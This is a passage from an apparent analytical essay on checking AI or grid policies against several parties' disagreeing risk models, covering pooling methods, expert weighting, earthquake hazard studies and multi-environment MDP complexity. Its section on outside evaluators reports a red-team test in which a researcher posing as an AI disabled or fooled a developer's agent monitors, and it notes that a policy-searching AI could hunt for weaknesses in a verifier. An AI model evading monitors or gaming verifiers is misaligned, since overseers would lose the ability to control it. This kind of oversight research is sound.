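These methods work best when experts disagree because they know different things. For example, a battery engineer may learn from the summary that a colleague has seen cells fail at −20 °C, and can take that into account. The methods are less useful when everyone has the same evidence but disagrees about its strength, as A and B do. Experts may also move toward the group's answer simply because it is the group's answer, and the facilitator can't easily distinguish this from learning.

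The procedure produces a number even if the experts never agree. Suppose that after the last round five of nine experts put the failure rate at 2% and four put it at 20%. The median is 2%, so policy 1 passes. If one expert changes from 2% to 20%, the median jumps to 20% and the policy fails. When opinion splits into two camps, the median amounts to a majority vote, and the smaller camp's estimate has no effect on the result. The mean moves less, from 10% to 12%, but has the faults of any averaged input. A facilitator can publish the spread of answers beside the central figure, but this protects people only if the verifier uses the spread.

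Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, propose a shared model for measuring the harm that AI adds to cyberattacks. For each type of attack, they multiply the expected number of attempts per year by the probability that an attempt succeeds and the harm a successful attempt does, then subtract the harm expected without AI. They also apply a factor for how the developer releases the system, because anyone can copy and alter an AI whose internal parameters are public. For now, they use illustrative values of their own for the attack volumes, success probabilities and release factors. They say a mature version would replace these with IDEA estimates, incident data and audited measurements.

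Anterola and colleagues gave no number for biological weapons because they found the evidence too thin to support one. That is an honest way to treat an open question, and expert panels could do it more often. But a verifier can't compute a risk from a model with a missing value.

### Deferring to one modeller

The parties could agree on who writes the model instead of agreeing on the numbers in it. A and B might ask a national energy laboratory to write it, and promise in advance to accept the result. This is quick, and the model is likely to be more internally consistent than one a committee assembled. It also makes sense if A and B each trust the laboratory more than they trust each other.

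The laboratory then settles every remaining disagreement. If it chooses 3%, B may still believe 20%, but that belief no longer affects which policies qualify. B has the most influence before the work starts, so parties who disagree about batteries may end up disagreeing about whom to appoint. If the laboratory thinks the evidence is insufficient to choose between the two figures, it can return a range, which leaves the original disagreement unresolved.

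Adopting the developer's model takes even less work. The developer knows its own system best and often holds data that nobody else has seen. But the other parties are responding to a finished document, so any unresolved disagreement becomes an objection to it. The developer's model stands unless an objector can block the policy.

A developer can at least publish the objections. In 2025 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude AI models, released a pilot report on the risk that its models might commit sabotage. It published two reviews with the report, one by an internal team and one by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. The team that wrote the report largely agreed with the reviews but didn't endorse every concern in them. It thought more time and discussion could have resolved some disagreements, but chose to publish without waiting for consensus. Readers got something close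 to an "agree to disagree" record in prose. They could see the reviewers' doubts, but the report's conclusion was still the developer's.

### Is one model worth having?

With a shared model, the parties can be sure they are discussing the same thing. A safety specification refers to quantities in a world model. If "blackout" means any loss of supply in A's model and a loss lasting over an hour in B's, their risk figures aren't comparable, and they can't tell how much they disagree. Davidad makes the related point that people would have to restate their preferences whenever the underlying causal model changed. Dalrymple describes a single modelling language as a workbench for stakeholders, domain experts and AI assistants.

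This is a strong argument for a shared language, but it doesn't show that a shared model is needed. A and B can define "blackout" identically and use the same fault tree but still enter different failure rates.

With a single model, there is also only one proof to audit. Ammann expects that as AI makes proofs easier to produce, trust will depend on the specifications and assumptions behind them, which people will still have to check carefully. Expert attention is scarce, and two models with different structures could take nearly twice as long to audit as one. If the models differ only in one number, the second adds very little work. Using one model therefore saves the most work when the parties' views of the world differ most, which is also when they will find it hardest to agree on one.

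The argument from evidence is the best of the three. If A and B know that one failure rate must go into the model, they have a reason to pay for a cold-weather battery trial. If each can keep its own figure, they can postpone the trial indefinitely. But this pressure helps only if a trial can be run in the time available. Otherwise it pushes one party to concede, and that party may concede because it has fewer engineers rather than because its case is weaker.

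However, a shared model is a single point of failure. If A's model is the shared one but B is right about the batteries, the verifier will certify policy 1, with no second model to check the result against. The error also affects every other policy that uses the batteries. The problem may get worse if an AI searches for policies that pass, since the search will tend to favour policies whose risks the model understates.

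The other objection is that agreement on a model can hide a disagreement about the world. Suppose that after a long review A and B agree that each battery bank has a 2% chance of failing in a season. One modeller treats the two failures as independent and gets a blackout risk of 0.04%. Another assumes that banks fail only in exceptionally hard winters, which make up 2.5% of all winters, and that each bank then has an 80% chance of failing, independently of the other. Each bank still fails in 2% of seasons (0.025 × 0.8), but both fail in 1.6% (0.025 × 0.8 × 0.8). The policy meets the 1% threshold in the first model and fails it in the second, although both models use the agreed 2% figure. B might approve the first model without noticing that it leaves out B's own worry about cold weather.

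Real risk models involve equally consequential choices. To measure how much harm AI adds to cybercrime, Anterola and colleagues need an estimate of the harm cybercrime already does. They start from about $500 billion a year worldwide, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Losses reported to the FBI in 2024 came to $16.6 billion, about a thirtieth as much. They argue that reported losses are a lower bound, and warn that the larger figure counts spending on defence and omits stolen intellectual property. Because they explain the choice, readers can dispute it, whereas few readers would have known there was a choice if they had simply printed the smaller figure.

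Sometimes a definition contains the factual claim. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz objects to a change in how Anthropic describes the threat from novel biological and chemical weapons. The earlier test was whether an AI model could significantly help people who want to cause harm. The new test is whether it could "functionally substitute for scarce human expertise", meaning that of world-leading specialists. He thinks the new test is harder to meet and presupposes that a lack of such specialists is the only obstacle that counts. He adds that Anthropic describes the change as a revision in its policy but as a clarification in its system card.

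He rejects Anthropic's explanation for the new wording. Their dispute is partly about what stops people from making such weapons, which is a question of fact. Once the definition of the threshold includes an answer to that question, a reviewer who disagrees with the answer has no estimate to challenge.

### What AI developers and outside evaluators do now

The companies that build the most capable AI systems mostly rely on their own models of risk, with some outside testing and review. These are models only in a loose sense. They are largely prose arguments backed by tests and surveys, and a verifier could not compare a conclusion such as "very low" with a probability threshold.

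The companies' assessments are also hard to compare. Anterola and colleagues note that developers often use internal tests, which makes it difficult for outsiders to verify whether a system has crossed a threshold. OpenAI's "High" threshold for cyber risk depends on what a system can do, while Google DeepMind's depends on how much extra harm to expect. A system can therefore cross OpenAI's threshold without crossing Google DeepMind's.

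No shared scientific model is available to replace these assessments. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) report a lack of stable scientific consensus and attribute it to the pace of technical change. They also find that most organisations don't systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems, and a model can't assign a probability to a scenario its makers left out.

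In the second Singapore Consensus, published in July 2026 (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), more than 100 contributors from 13 countries agree on which safety research is most urgent. Their priorities include research on practical thresholds for unacceptable biological risk, but they haven't agreed on a model that would show which systems exceed such a threshold.

Anthropic's documents show how a developer reasons in practice. The company publishes a system card, an account of its tests and safeguards, with each new AI model. In February 2026 it also issued a broader risk report and said it expected to publish one every three to six months. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, from July, argues partly by comparison with Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had already judged to pose very low alignment risk (the risk that a system pursues aims its developers didn't intend).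 Opus 5 is no more capable overall than Fable 5, and Anthropic saw no new worrying signs in its alignment.

That argument is reasonable if the judgement about Fable 5 was right, but any error in that judgement carries over to Opus 5. The comparison is also less useful for a system that goes beyond its predecessors. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 says the newer model does so in coding and several other fields.

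Outsiders have checked some of these arguments. In March 2026, METR (2026) published a review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic gave METR the unredacted text, and METR also assessed the redactions, including whether it agreed with the stated reasons for them. METR checked Anthropic's world model rather than building its own, and it agreed with Anthropic's assessment of the risk.

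A review in May was more critical of the developer. METR (2026) examined Anthropic's claim that catastrophic risk from automated AI research was very low, and said it would likely have disagreed if it had had only Anthropic's evidence. Part of that evidence came from surveys about how the company used its own AI models, for which METR wanted a larger sample, different framing and more finely graded answers. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) also objects to the structure of the argument, which misses the possibility that AI greatly speeds up AI research before it can fully automate that research. B would recognise this objection, because it concerns a path to harm that the model leaves out.

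METR nevertheless accepted the conclusion. Its own evaluations suggested that Opus 4.6 couldn't do AI research in key domains, and nobody had publicly reported it automating one. METR found the developer's model inadequate but reached the same verdict from its own evidence, much as A and B both accept policy 3 for different reasons. This kind of agreement is fragile, because a stronger system could meet the conditions of one side's argument but not the other's. METR's verdict covers only Opus 4.6 and less capable models.

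Reviews of this sort aren't automatic. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern Anthropic, can request an outside review of the company's August 2026 risk report. *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026) reports that it had not done so.

METR has also made its own assessment, instead of reviewing a developer's. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot study of AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and of the risk that such agents might start operating outside their developers' control. METR still depended on the companies for access, and it had to state whether redacted information affected its conclusions. An outsider can build its own model, but much of the data for it will come from the developer.

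Working on site can reduce that dependence. According to METR's *June 2026 Progress Report* (2026), one of its researchers spent weeks inside Anthropic, with access to internal systems, testing the software that monitors the company's AI agents for severe misbehaviour. Acting as an AI, the researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. But the monitors would have caught the attempt almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming. METR concluded that current AI models would find the monitors very hard to beat. That conclusion assumes that an AI would have to plan sabotage where the monitors can read it, so someone with a different model of how AI systems reason could reject the conclusion without disputing the experiment.

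## Where do the weights in a mixture come from, and how much do they decide?

When no single model is acceptable to everyone, A and B can each keep their own and let the verifier average the results. They then have to agree on weights, and on the grid a small change in the weights can change a verdict. Setting the weighted average equal to 1% and solving for A's weight gives the points at which each policy starts or stops qualifying:

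| Weight on A's model | Qualifying set |
|---|---|
| Below 37.5% | 2, 3 |
| 37.5% to about 42.9% | 2, 3, 4 |
| About 42.9% to 75.8% | 3, 4 |
| Above about 75.8% | 1, 3, 4 |

The gas policy passes with a 40/60 split and fails with 45/55, but few people could say why 40/60 is the better split. The parties also have to choose what kind of average to take, and that choice can matter even more than the weights.

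### Two kinds of average

The weighted average in the mixture rule is called linear pooling. The main alternative is logarithmic pooling, which multiplies the parties' probabilities instead of adding them, with the weights as exponents, and then rescales the results so that they sum to one. If party i gives an outcome x the probability p_i(x), the pooled probability is

p(x) = p_1(x)^(w_1) · … · p_n(x)^(w_n) / Z,

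where Z is the sum of the same product over all possible outcomes. With two parties and equal weights, the product is the square root of their two probabilities multiplied together.

For policy 1, A puts the risk of a blackout at 0.04% and B at 4%. The square root of 0.0004 × 0.04 is 0.0040. For a season without a blackout, the square root of 0.9996 × 0.96 is 0.9796. Dividing 0.0040 by the sum of the two square roots gives a pooled risk of about 0.41%, so the policy passes. Linear pooling gives 2.02%, so the policy fails. The next table gives the pooled risks of all four policies at equal weights.

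| Method | 1. Batteries | 2. Gas | 3. Half and half | 4. Mostly batteries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 2.02% | 1.10% | 0.85% | 0.90% |
| Logarithmic | 0.41% | 0.85% | 0.85% | 0.81% |

Every policy passes under logarithmic pooling, and the battery policy looks like the safest of the four, whereas under linear pooling it looks like the most dangerous. Logarithmic pooling works with ratios, so A's estimate for the battery policy, which is a hundredth of B's, pulls the result down as strongly as B's pulls it up. In a linear average, A's 0.04% is so close to zero that lowering it to 0.004% would barely change the result. For the battery policy to pass, A would need about 76% of the weight under linear pooling, but only about 31% under logarithmic pooling.

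If one party says that a blackout is impossible, the pooled risk is zero whatever the others think, because zero raised to any positive power is zero. The exception is when another party is certain of a blackout, in which case the result is undefined. For example, if nine parties put the risk at 50% and a tenth, with a weight of only 1%, puts it at zero, the pooled risk is zero.

Banning zeros doesn't solve the problem with logarithmic pooling. If B puts the risk of a blackout at 50% and the weights are equal, A can bring the pooled risk down to 1% by claiming a risk of about one in 9,800. Linear pooling would give at least 25%, whatever A claimed. For a safety test, this seems a serious objection to logarithmic pooling, because it lets one confident party outweigh any number of worried ones.

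### What each kind of average preserves

An advantage of linear pooling is that a verifier needs only each party's risk of a blackout to calculate the pooled risk, however anyone divides blackouts into types. If there are at least three possible outcomes, linear pooling is the only method that has this property and also leaves the parties' probabilities unchanged when they all agree.

Logarithmic pooling lacks this property, so the pooled risk can depend on how the verifier divides the outcomes. Suppose A and B both put a policy's blackout risk at 1.2%, so both reject it. A attributes 1.1 percentage points of that risk to gas and 0.1 to batteries, and B does the opposite. If the verifier pools "blackout" and "no blackout", the result is 1.2% and the policy fails. If it pools "gas blackout", "battery blackout" and "no blackout", each kind of blackout gets about 0.33%, the total is 0.67%, and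 the policy passes even though both parties reject it.

Logarithmic pooling, like averaging the input, loses the link between the two banks' failures. Pooling A's and B's probabilities for every combination of bank failures gives a model in which each bank fails independently with probability 6.7%, so both fail with probability 0.44%.

The main argument for logarithmic pooling is that the parties get the same result whether they update on new evidence before or after pooling. Suppose A thinks a cold winter is 50% likely and B thinks it is 10% likely. A forecast then arrives that both agree is four times as likely before a cold winter as before a mild one. By Bayes' rule, A moves to 80% and B to 31%, and their linear average is 55%. Averaging first gives 30%, which the forecast raises to 63%. Logarithmic pooling with equal weights gives 57% in either order. The forecast multiplies each party's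 odds by four, and because the weights sum to one, it also multiplies the pooled odds by four.

Linear pooling with fixed weights generally fails this test, although updating the weights as well removes the inconsistency. Logarithmic pooling also helps A and B less than it appears to, because the benefit depends on their agreeing about what the evidence implies, and their dispute about the batteries began because they disagree about that.

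Linear pooling seems better than logarithmic pooling for testing against a probability threshold, because it gives the overall chance of harm when each weight is the probability that a party is right. The logarithmic result can't be interpreted that way. This argument for linear pooling fails if the weights are anything else.

### Choosing the weights

Equal weights are the usual starting point, and Brandl (2020) gives a formal argument for them in *Belief-Averaging and Relative Utilitarianism*. He asks how a society of at least three people should rank uncertain options when its members differ in both beliefs and tastes. He shows that, under six conditions, the society must average its members' beliefs equally and add up their utilities, after rescaling each person's utilities to run from 0 to 1. One condition is that nobody can impose a belief on society. Another, anonymity, is that society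 must treat everyone alike.

Anonymity makes the weights equal. Brandl finds that without it, the other conditions still require a weighted average of beliefs, but each person can have a different positive weight. So the argument for equality rests on treating people symmetrically, and it gives no reason to think that they are equally likely to be right. Nascimento (2026), in *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation*, proves a related result. If a decision-maker departs from unanimous preferences by no more than a small amount ε, its utility function lies within ε/2 of some weighted sum of the individuals' utilities. The theorem doesn't determine what the weights should be.

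Of the possible sources of weights, tested performance bears most directly on who is right. The best-known method is mathematician Roger Cooke's classical model. An analyst asks each expert questions whose answers the analyst knows or will soon know, such as how many batteries of an older type failed last January, and the experts answer with ranges. Experts get more weight if the true values fall inside their ranges about as often as they said, and if the ranges are narrow enough to be informative. An expert whose ranges miss too often can get zero weight.

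A and B could take such a test, and the result would be easier to defend than an appeal to reputation. But suitable questions are hard to find, because the good records are for mild winters and the dispute is about severe ones. A might do better than B on every question that anyone can check and still be wrong about severe winters.

Having more at stake is a poor reason to give a party more weight in the mixture, although some people would do so. Suppose B is a town whose hospital depends on the grid, while A would lose only a day's revenue. B's exposure is a good reason to give it more say over the threshold, but it doesn't make the batteries any more likely to fail. Raising B's weight to reflect its interests would also make a disagreement about values look like a judgement about facts. If B has learned something about the batteries from local experience, a performance test is a better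 way to check it than raising B's weight.

The main advantage of negotiation is that it can always produce weights. But if the parties have already seen the risks, they know the switching points in the table above. A will hold out for 76% and B for less than 43%, so they are in effect bargaining over batteries and gas. They can avoid this by fixing the weights before anyone computes a risk. Even then, a bargained weight is not the probability that a model is correct. An average of 0.9% built on such weights is therefore a kind of score, and it is hard to justify comparing it with a 1% limit on the probability of a blackout.

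### When one party supplies almost the whole average

Suppose five parties have equal weights. Four put a policy's risk at 0.01% and the fifth puts it at 10%. The mean is 2.008%, so the policy fails. The fifth party contributes 2 of those 2.008 percentage points, and the policy would still fail if the other four had put the risk at zero. The median is 0.01%, and logarithmic pooling gives about 0.04%.

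A low estimate has much less effect on a linear average than a high one. If four parties say 10% and the fifth says 0.01%, the mean is still about 8%. When estimates differ widely, the most worried party therefore has much more influence than the most relaxed one, even if their weights are equal.

Rejecting the policy is correct if there really is a one-in-five chance that the fifth party is right, because the risk is then about 2%. But the one-in-five usually comes from counting the parties consulted. If the organisers had invited six more parties who agreed with the majority, the mean would have been 0.92% and the policy would have passed, although nobody had learned anything new about it.

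### Earthquakes at American nuclear plants

Regulators faced this problem in the late 1980s. The US Geological Survey had warned that an earthquake like the 1886 one in Charleston, South Carolina, might happen elsewhere along the eastern seaboard. Two large studies then estimated the earthquake hazard at nuclear sites east of the Rocky Mountains. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory studied 69 sites for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), the electricity industry's research body, sponsored the other study. Both produced hazard curves, which give the chance per year that shaking at a site will exceed each level of strength.

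Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues (1997) report in *Recommendations for Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis* that in the Livermore study, each member of a group of ground-motion experts weighted a set of models that predict how strongly the ground shakes at a given distance from an earthquake. In the EPRI study, a single team of analysts chose the weights for three models.

For most eastern sites, the two mean curves were far apart, while the medians differed much less. A National Research Council panel that reviewed the later guidance reports that the studies ranked the sites in roughly the same order, but Livermore's figures were consistently higher. The panel explains the gap between the means by the same effect as in the five-party example, which is that an arithmetic average gives "greatest weight to the largest numbers" when estimates span several orders of magnitude.

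One expert's answers could noticeably change how strong an earthquake engineers had to plan for. A Department of Energy standard, DOE (1992), plots Livermore's mean hazard for the Savannah River Site with and without Livermore's fifth ground-motion expert, listed in the records as LLNL-AE5, whose inclusion was controversial. A reviewer of the draft objected that DOE had put the expert back in after an earlier version left the expert out, and said this raised the estimate of peak ground acceleration by about 25–40%. That figure is for an average that DOE used in its guidelines, so it doesn't measure the expert's effect on Livermore's own mean.

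When Livermore first tried to explain the gap with EPRI, it found that the studies had used different minimum earthquake sizes and different ground-motion models, and that only Livermore had corrected for local site conditions. The minimum sizes and site corrections are differences in what the studies calculated rather than disagreements about earthquakes, much as A and B might mean different things by "blackout". The National Research Council noted that this explained how the answers came to differ, but not why competent analysts had chosen such different inputs.

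In the early 1990s Livermore questioned its experts again. This time it held a one-day workshop and then interviewed each expert separately, asking for estimates of ground motion at particular magnitudes and distances, along with their uncertainty. Livermore's researchers concluded that the gap came from how the studies had elicited the experts' views. The National Research Council reports that accounting for this reduced the difference between the mean curves from orders of magnitude to small factors. At Savannah River, the revised Livermore means in the DOE standard are significantly lower than the originals.

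So better questions closed more of the gap than a new way of averaging would have needed to. That is encouraging for A and B, because some of their disagreement may also come from the wording of the question. But agreement between two studies doesn't prove that either is right, and the evidence doesn't show that the lower figures were more accurate.

The NRC, the Department of Energy and EPRI had meanwhile set up the seven-member Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC). Some of those involved wanted it to settle which study was correct. It chose instead to write guidance for future studies, and Budnitz and colleagues published it in 1997. Their main conclusion was that studies differed more because of their procedures than because of their science.

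The committee still prefers equal weights, but only if the experts are equally credible, depend on each other's data and models to the same degree, and are a fair sample of their profession. To try to create these conditions, the committee recommends long structured discussions led by a "technical facilitator/integrator" who takes responsibility for the combined result. The experts evaluate all the available models rather than advocate their own.

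Sometimes an expert still holds an extreme view after discussion. Budnitz and colleagues give the example of an expert who was certain that earthquakes of the highest intensity on the Mercalli scale could occur throughout the northwestern United States. On a panel of five, equal weighting gives that expert a weight of 1/5. But if only one in a hundred specialists would agree, the committee thinks a weight of 1/100 may be more appropriate. In the five-party example, cutting the fifth party's weight from 1/5 to 1/100 would reduce the mean from 2.008% to 0.11%.

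The weights then describe how common a view is among specialists, which is a factual question that a survey could help answer. It may also be easier to agree on. At the committee's workshops, experts disagreed about which single ground-motion model they would use, but they gave remarkably similar weights when asked to weight all the models. A and B might likewise agree that most battery engineers would say 2% without agreeing that 2% is right.

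The approach has two drawbacks for a dispute between stakeholders. First, under the guidance there is little reason to reduce the weight of an expert whose estimate is below average, because doing so would hardly change the mean. That is a sensible way to save effort, but it means that people who warn of danger will face more scrutiny than people who dismiss it. Second, a rare view can be correct, and a survey of the profession would not reveal that.

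The method also has the drawback of depending on the choice of suitable people. Budnitz and colleagues reproduce one set of rules, from a study of the Yucca Mountain nuclear waste site, under which the organisers may consider removing an expert who promotes one model to the exclusion of all others. A and B are each sure of their own failure rate, so both might be asked to leave. Although a regulator can remove a consultant this way, it can't remove a party whose consent the policy needs.

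The committee's process became the standard one for American nuclear sites. It defines four levels of study, which the NRC describes as increasing in complexity and cost. Only the highest level requires a formal panel of experts. Federal rules require an applicant to address the uncertainty in the earthquake that a reactor must withstand, for example with a probabilistic analysis. The NRC presents the 1997 guidance as a response to that requirement. Two more detailed guides have followed, NUREG-2117 and NUREG-2213, and the second is the current version.

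### Pooled estimates of AI misuse

Researchers have begun to pool expert estimates of AI risk in a similar way. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), from a project led by the non-profit SaferAI, presents nine models of AI-assisted cyberattacks. Each model combines the number of attackers, how often they attack, their chance of success and the damage they do into an expected loss in dollars per year. Pooling the experts' estimates raises the same problem here as it does for probabilities of harm.

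One of the nine models covers ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses. For this model, they recruited nine cybersecurity experts out of 43 they approached. Following the IDEA protocol, the experts estimated how each factor would change if attackers had AI systems of various abilities. Each expert gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay between those two.

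The simulation that combines these answers repeatedly picks one expert at random, with equal probability, and draws every factor from that expert's estimates. This is linear pooling with equal weights, and it mixes whole models rather than averaging inputs. If an expert expects both more attackers and more damage per attack, the simulation keeps those beliefs together, as the mixture rule does with B's worries about both battery banks.

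As in the earthquake studies, high estimates pull the mean upwards. The mean of the experts' pooled distribution lies above its interquartile range, so more than three-quarters of the simulated outcomes are below the mean. Murray and colleagues found that the experts' estimates varied far more for quantities, such as the number of attackers, than for probabilities, which can't exceed one. A single very high estimate of a quantity can therefore raise the mean a lot.

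They also give a reason not to base weights on how sure people say they are. If experts took disagreement as a sign that they might be wrong, those furthest from the group's average would give the widest ranges. The correlation between an expert's distance from the average and the width of their range varied from 0.08 to 0.8, with a mean of 0.38. Some experts were far from everyone else but almost as confident. They may still be right, since the whole group could be far from the truth, but stated confidence is a poor guide for setting weights.

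Collecting human estimates is slow, so for the other eight models Murray and colleagues used five simulated experts, each a copy of Claude Sonnet 4.5 prompted with a different professional background. On the ransomware model, where both groups gave estimates, the human experts expected a much larger increase in total risk, in places more than ten times as large. The simulated experts' estimates were also closer together, perhaps only because five personas of one system are less diverse than nine people. The researchers advise against using their exact figures for decisions yet.

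With a gap that large, who is on the panel matters at least as much as how its members are weighted. If the simulated experts' average were a tenth of the human experts' average, adding the five simulated experts to the nine human ones with equal weights would lower the pooled mean by about a third.

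## Can a policy be checked against every party's model, and what if none passes?

A and B can avoid bargaining over weights by testing the policy against both models. The test requires only one verification run per model. Designing a policy that will pass is much harder, and sometimes no policy passes both.

### Checking a policy and finding one

Engineers often model a system like the grid as a Markov decision process, which has a set of states, a set of actions and, for each state and action, the probability of moving to each possible next state. A state might record which battery banks are working and how cold it is, and an action might be to discharge a bank or start a gas turbine. The probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the grid reached that state.

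Fixing the policy removes the choice of actions and leaves a Markov chain, which moves from state to state with known probabilities. If the policy needs only limited memory, the verifier can find the chance of a blackout by solving a system of linear equations, once with A's probabilities and once with B's. With n parties, this takes n runs, which can be done in any order or in parallel. *A PSPACE Algorithm for Almost-Sure Rabin Objectives in Multi-Environment MDPs* (2024) uses the same principle that a policy succeeds across a set of models exactly when it succeeds in each of them.

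Finding a policy is a different task from checking one. A designer with one model can work backwards from the end of the season and choose the best action in each state. With two models, the best action may depend on which one is true, and the controller doesn't have that information. It therefore has to behave the same way under both models whenever it has received the same observations.

Raskin and Sankur (2014), in *Multiple-Environment Markov Decision Processes*, gave this problem its standard form. Several models share the same states and actions but have different transition probabilities. One of them holds throughout, but the controller isn't told which. Their example is a treatment that must work for two patient populations that doctors can't tell apart. Bovy, Suilen and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Environment POMDPs*, extend the idea to controllers that see only part of the state,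 and mention disagreement between domain experts as one source of such sets of models.

Raskin's survey *An Introduction to Multi-Environment Markov Decision Processes* (2026) distinguishes a "universal" version of the problem, in which the policy must do well in every model, from a "prior" version, which averages over the models with given probabilities. These versions apply the every-model rule and the mixture rule, respectively, to the search for a policy. Steimle and colleagues' multi-model decision processes also use weights. In their case study, they look for one plan for managing blood pressure and cholesterol when published models of heart risk conflict.

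### Policies that learn which model is true

A controller can sometimes work out which model it is in. Chatterjee, Doyen and colleagues (2025), in *The Value Problem for Multiple-Environment MDPs with Parity Objective*, illustrate this with a 52-card deck that has one card missing. The player can look at the top card and reshuffle as many times as they like before naming the missing card. Each possible missing card gives a different model, so there are 52 models. A player who waits until 51 different cards have appeared wins with probability 1 in every model, although any guess made at the start would be wrong in 51 of them.

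If the pack instead has one duplicate card, the player can look many times and name the card that appears most often. With enough looks, the chance of winning gets as close to 1 as the player likes, but it never reaches 1 because a different card could appear most often by chance.

The same approach can help on the grid. Suppose the controller can put a battery through ten cold-chamber trials before winter, and each party thinks a trial is as likely to fail as a battery bank is in a season (2% for A and 20% for B). If all ten succeed, the controller runs policy 1 (batteries), and otherwise it runs policy 2 (gas). Under A's model, the chance that all ten succeed is 82%, so the blackout risk is 0.82 × 0.04% + 0.18 × 1.8%, or about 0.36%. Under B's model, the chance is 11% and the risk is about 0.79%. Both parties accept this policy, although A rejects policy 2 and B rejects policy 1.

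The verifier can check the new policy with two runs, like any other, but the designer first has to find it. Ten trials have 1,024 possible records of success and failure, so there are 2¹⁰²⁴ policies that choose batteries or gas after each record. Only the number of failures matters here, which cuts the number of sensible rules to 2,048, but real problems often lack such a shortcut. The designer also can't choose the action for each record separately, because the 1% limits apply to the whole season. Whether the controller can use gas after one record and stay within the limits depends on what it does after all the others.

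### How hard the search is

With one model and a fully visible state, a designer can find the best policy in polynomial time, which usually makes large cases manageable. Raskin and Sankur proved that the search is NP-hard when the policy must meet a probability limit in each of two models, even if the system can never return to a state it has left. Nobody knows a polynomial-time method for any NP-hard problem, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. Steimle and colleagues found that finding the best policy for a weighted mixture of models is at least NP-hard too.

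Over a fixed period, such as a season, finding a policy that passes every party's model is PSPACE-complete. Such problems need only a moderate amount of computer memory but may take an enormous amount of time, and researchers generally believe they are harder than the hardest problems in NP. Bovy, Probine and colleagues (2026) show in *On the Complexity Gap Between POMDPs and Multi-Environment POMDPs* that even when the search is limited to simpler policies, which depend only on the current state and the date, it is as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers.

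In these results, disagreement makes the search much harder, but they assume the controller sees the full state of every battery. A real grid controller sees only instrument readings, and the search is then PSPACE-complete even with a single model. *Multi-Environment POMDPs with Finite-Horizon Objectives* (Brice, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) proves that it remains PSPACE-complete with any number of models, so A and B's dispute doesn't move this already very hard problem into a harder complexity class.

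The number of parties matters more if the threshold is zero. Raskin reports that finding a policy that is certain to succeed in every model is PSPACE-complete in general, but takes polynomial time for any fixed number of models. If the threshold is above zero and the task has no time limit, nobody knows whether any algorithm can always decide whether one policy can meet every model's limit, although algorithms exist for approximate answers.

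All of these are worst-case results, and actual cases may be easier. *Robust Almost-Sure Reachability in Multi-Environment MDPs* (2023) reports an algorithm that beat general methods for partly hidden states on a broad set of benchmarks, and Brice and colleagues found their own method significantly faster than the only earlier one. In guaranteed safe AI, the search is also left to whoever proposes the policy, which may itself be an AI, and the verifier only has to check the policy. But because the search is so hard, failing to find a qualifying policy is weak evidence that none exists.

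### Letting the worst case vary from state to state

Rectangular sets let the worst case differ from state to state. This makes the search easier because the designer can again work backwards from the end of the season, choosing at each state the action whose worst outcome is least bad, regardless of what happened earlier.

A rectangular set makes learning worthless. For the policy that tries the battery ten times before winter, the worst case can combine A's failure rate during the trials, which makes the battery likely to pass, with B's failure rate during the winter. The calculated risk is then 0.82 × 4% + 0.18 × 1.8%, or about 3.6%, and the policy fails, even though its risk was 0.36% under A's model and 0.79% under B's. Raskin and Sankur similarly criticize methods that treat each step's probabilities as independent, because these methods ignore what the controller could learn from the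 history and so tend to give guarantees that are too pessimistic. Brice and colleagues say that changing the model at each step may be "unnecessarily conservative".

Policies that involve no learning can fail too, as in the dispute over which battery bank is reliable. The same could happen to policy 3, the only one of the four original policies that both parties accept. If A's 0.8% risk is 0.7 percentage points from gas and 0.1 from batteries, and B's 0.9% is 0.1 from gas and 0.8 from batteries, combining the higher figure for each cause gives 1.5%.

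Still, the extra caution is sometimes warranted. A may know more about gas and B more about batteries, in which case the combined figure of 1.5% is right. If the parties take that possibility seriously, they can add it as a third model and test the policy against all three. This takes one more run and lets them include only the combinations they find plausible.

### Verifying against a convex set

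Dalrymple's open agency sketch applies worst-case checking on a much larger scale. Its world model is a convex set of probability distributions (a credal set), with ordinary probabilities where modellers have them and ranges where they don't. A policy would have to satisfy the specification under every distribution in the set.

If the set contained only A's model, B's model and the mixtures of the two, this would be the every-model rule. But the sketch describes a world model with several levels of detail, which could leave ranges open in many places. If 20 links each had two possible values that could vary independently, the set would have more than a million extreme cases. Most of them would combine values in ways no party had proposed.

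According to one commenter, the hope behind the sketch is that whenever an AI proposes a policy with a hidden harm, some model in the set should reveal it, so the policy fails in the worst case. The set must also keep enough ordinary probability for some useful policy to pass. The commenter told Dalrymple that the plan relied heavily on the assumption that one set could do both, and that a much smaller example should be possible if the idea was sound. By the commenter's account, Dalrymple agreed and said that producing one was on his list.

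A larger set of models would leave fewer weaknesses in the theorem, but fewer useful policies would pass. The grid is a very small example of the second effect, since a useful policy passes against the set that A's and B's models span but fails against the rectangular set built from the same figures. The grid doesn't test for weaknesses in the theorem, because nobody designed policy 3 to deceive the verifier. The commenter pointed out that any system capable of finding a qualifying policy would also be searching for those weaknesses.

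### Translating the specification

The results on multi-environment processes assume all the models have the same states and actions. Models that the parties build separately usually won't meet that condition. A's model might record only whether each bank is working, while B's tracks the temperature and charge of every cell.

The verifier then needs a separate translation of the specification for each model. "Blackout" could mean "both banks have failed" in A's model and "supplied power is below demand" in B's. These translations may give different results for a season in which both banks work but are nearly empty. If A's translation leaves out that kind of blackout, the policy can pass A's test because of the omission rather than because A thinks the risk is low.

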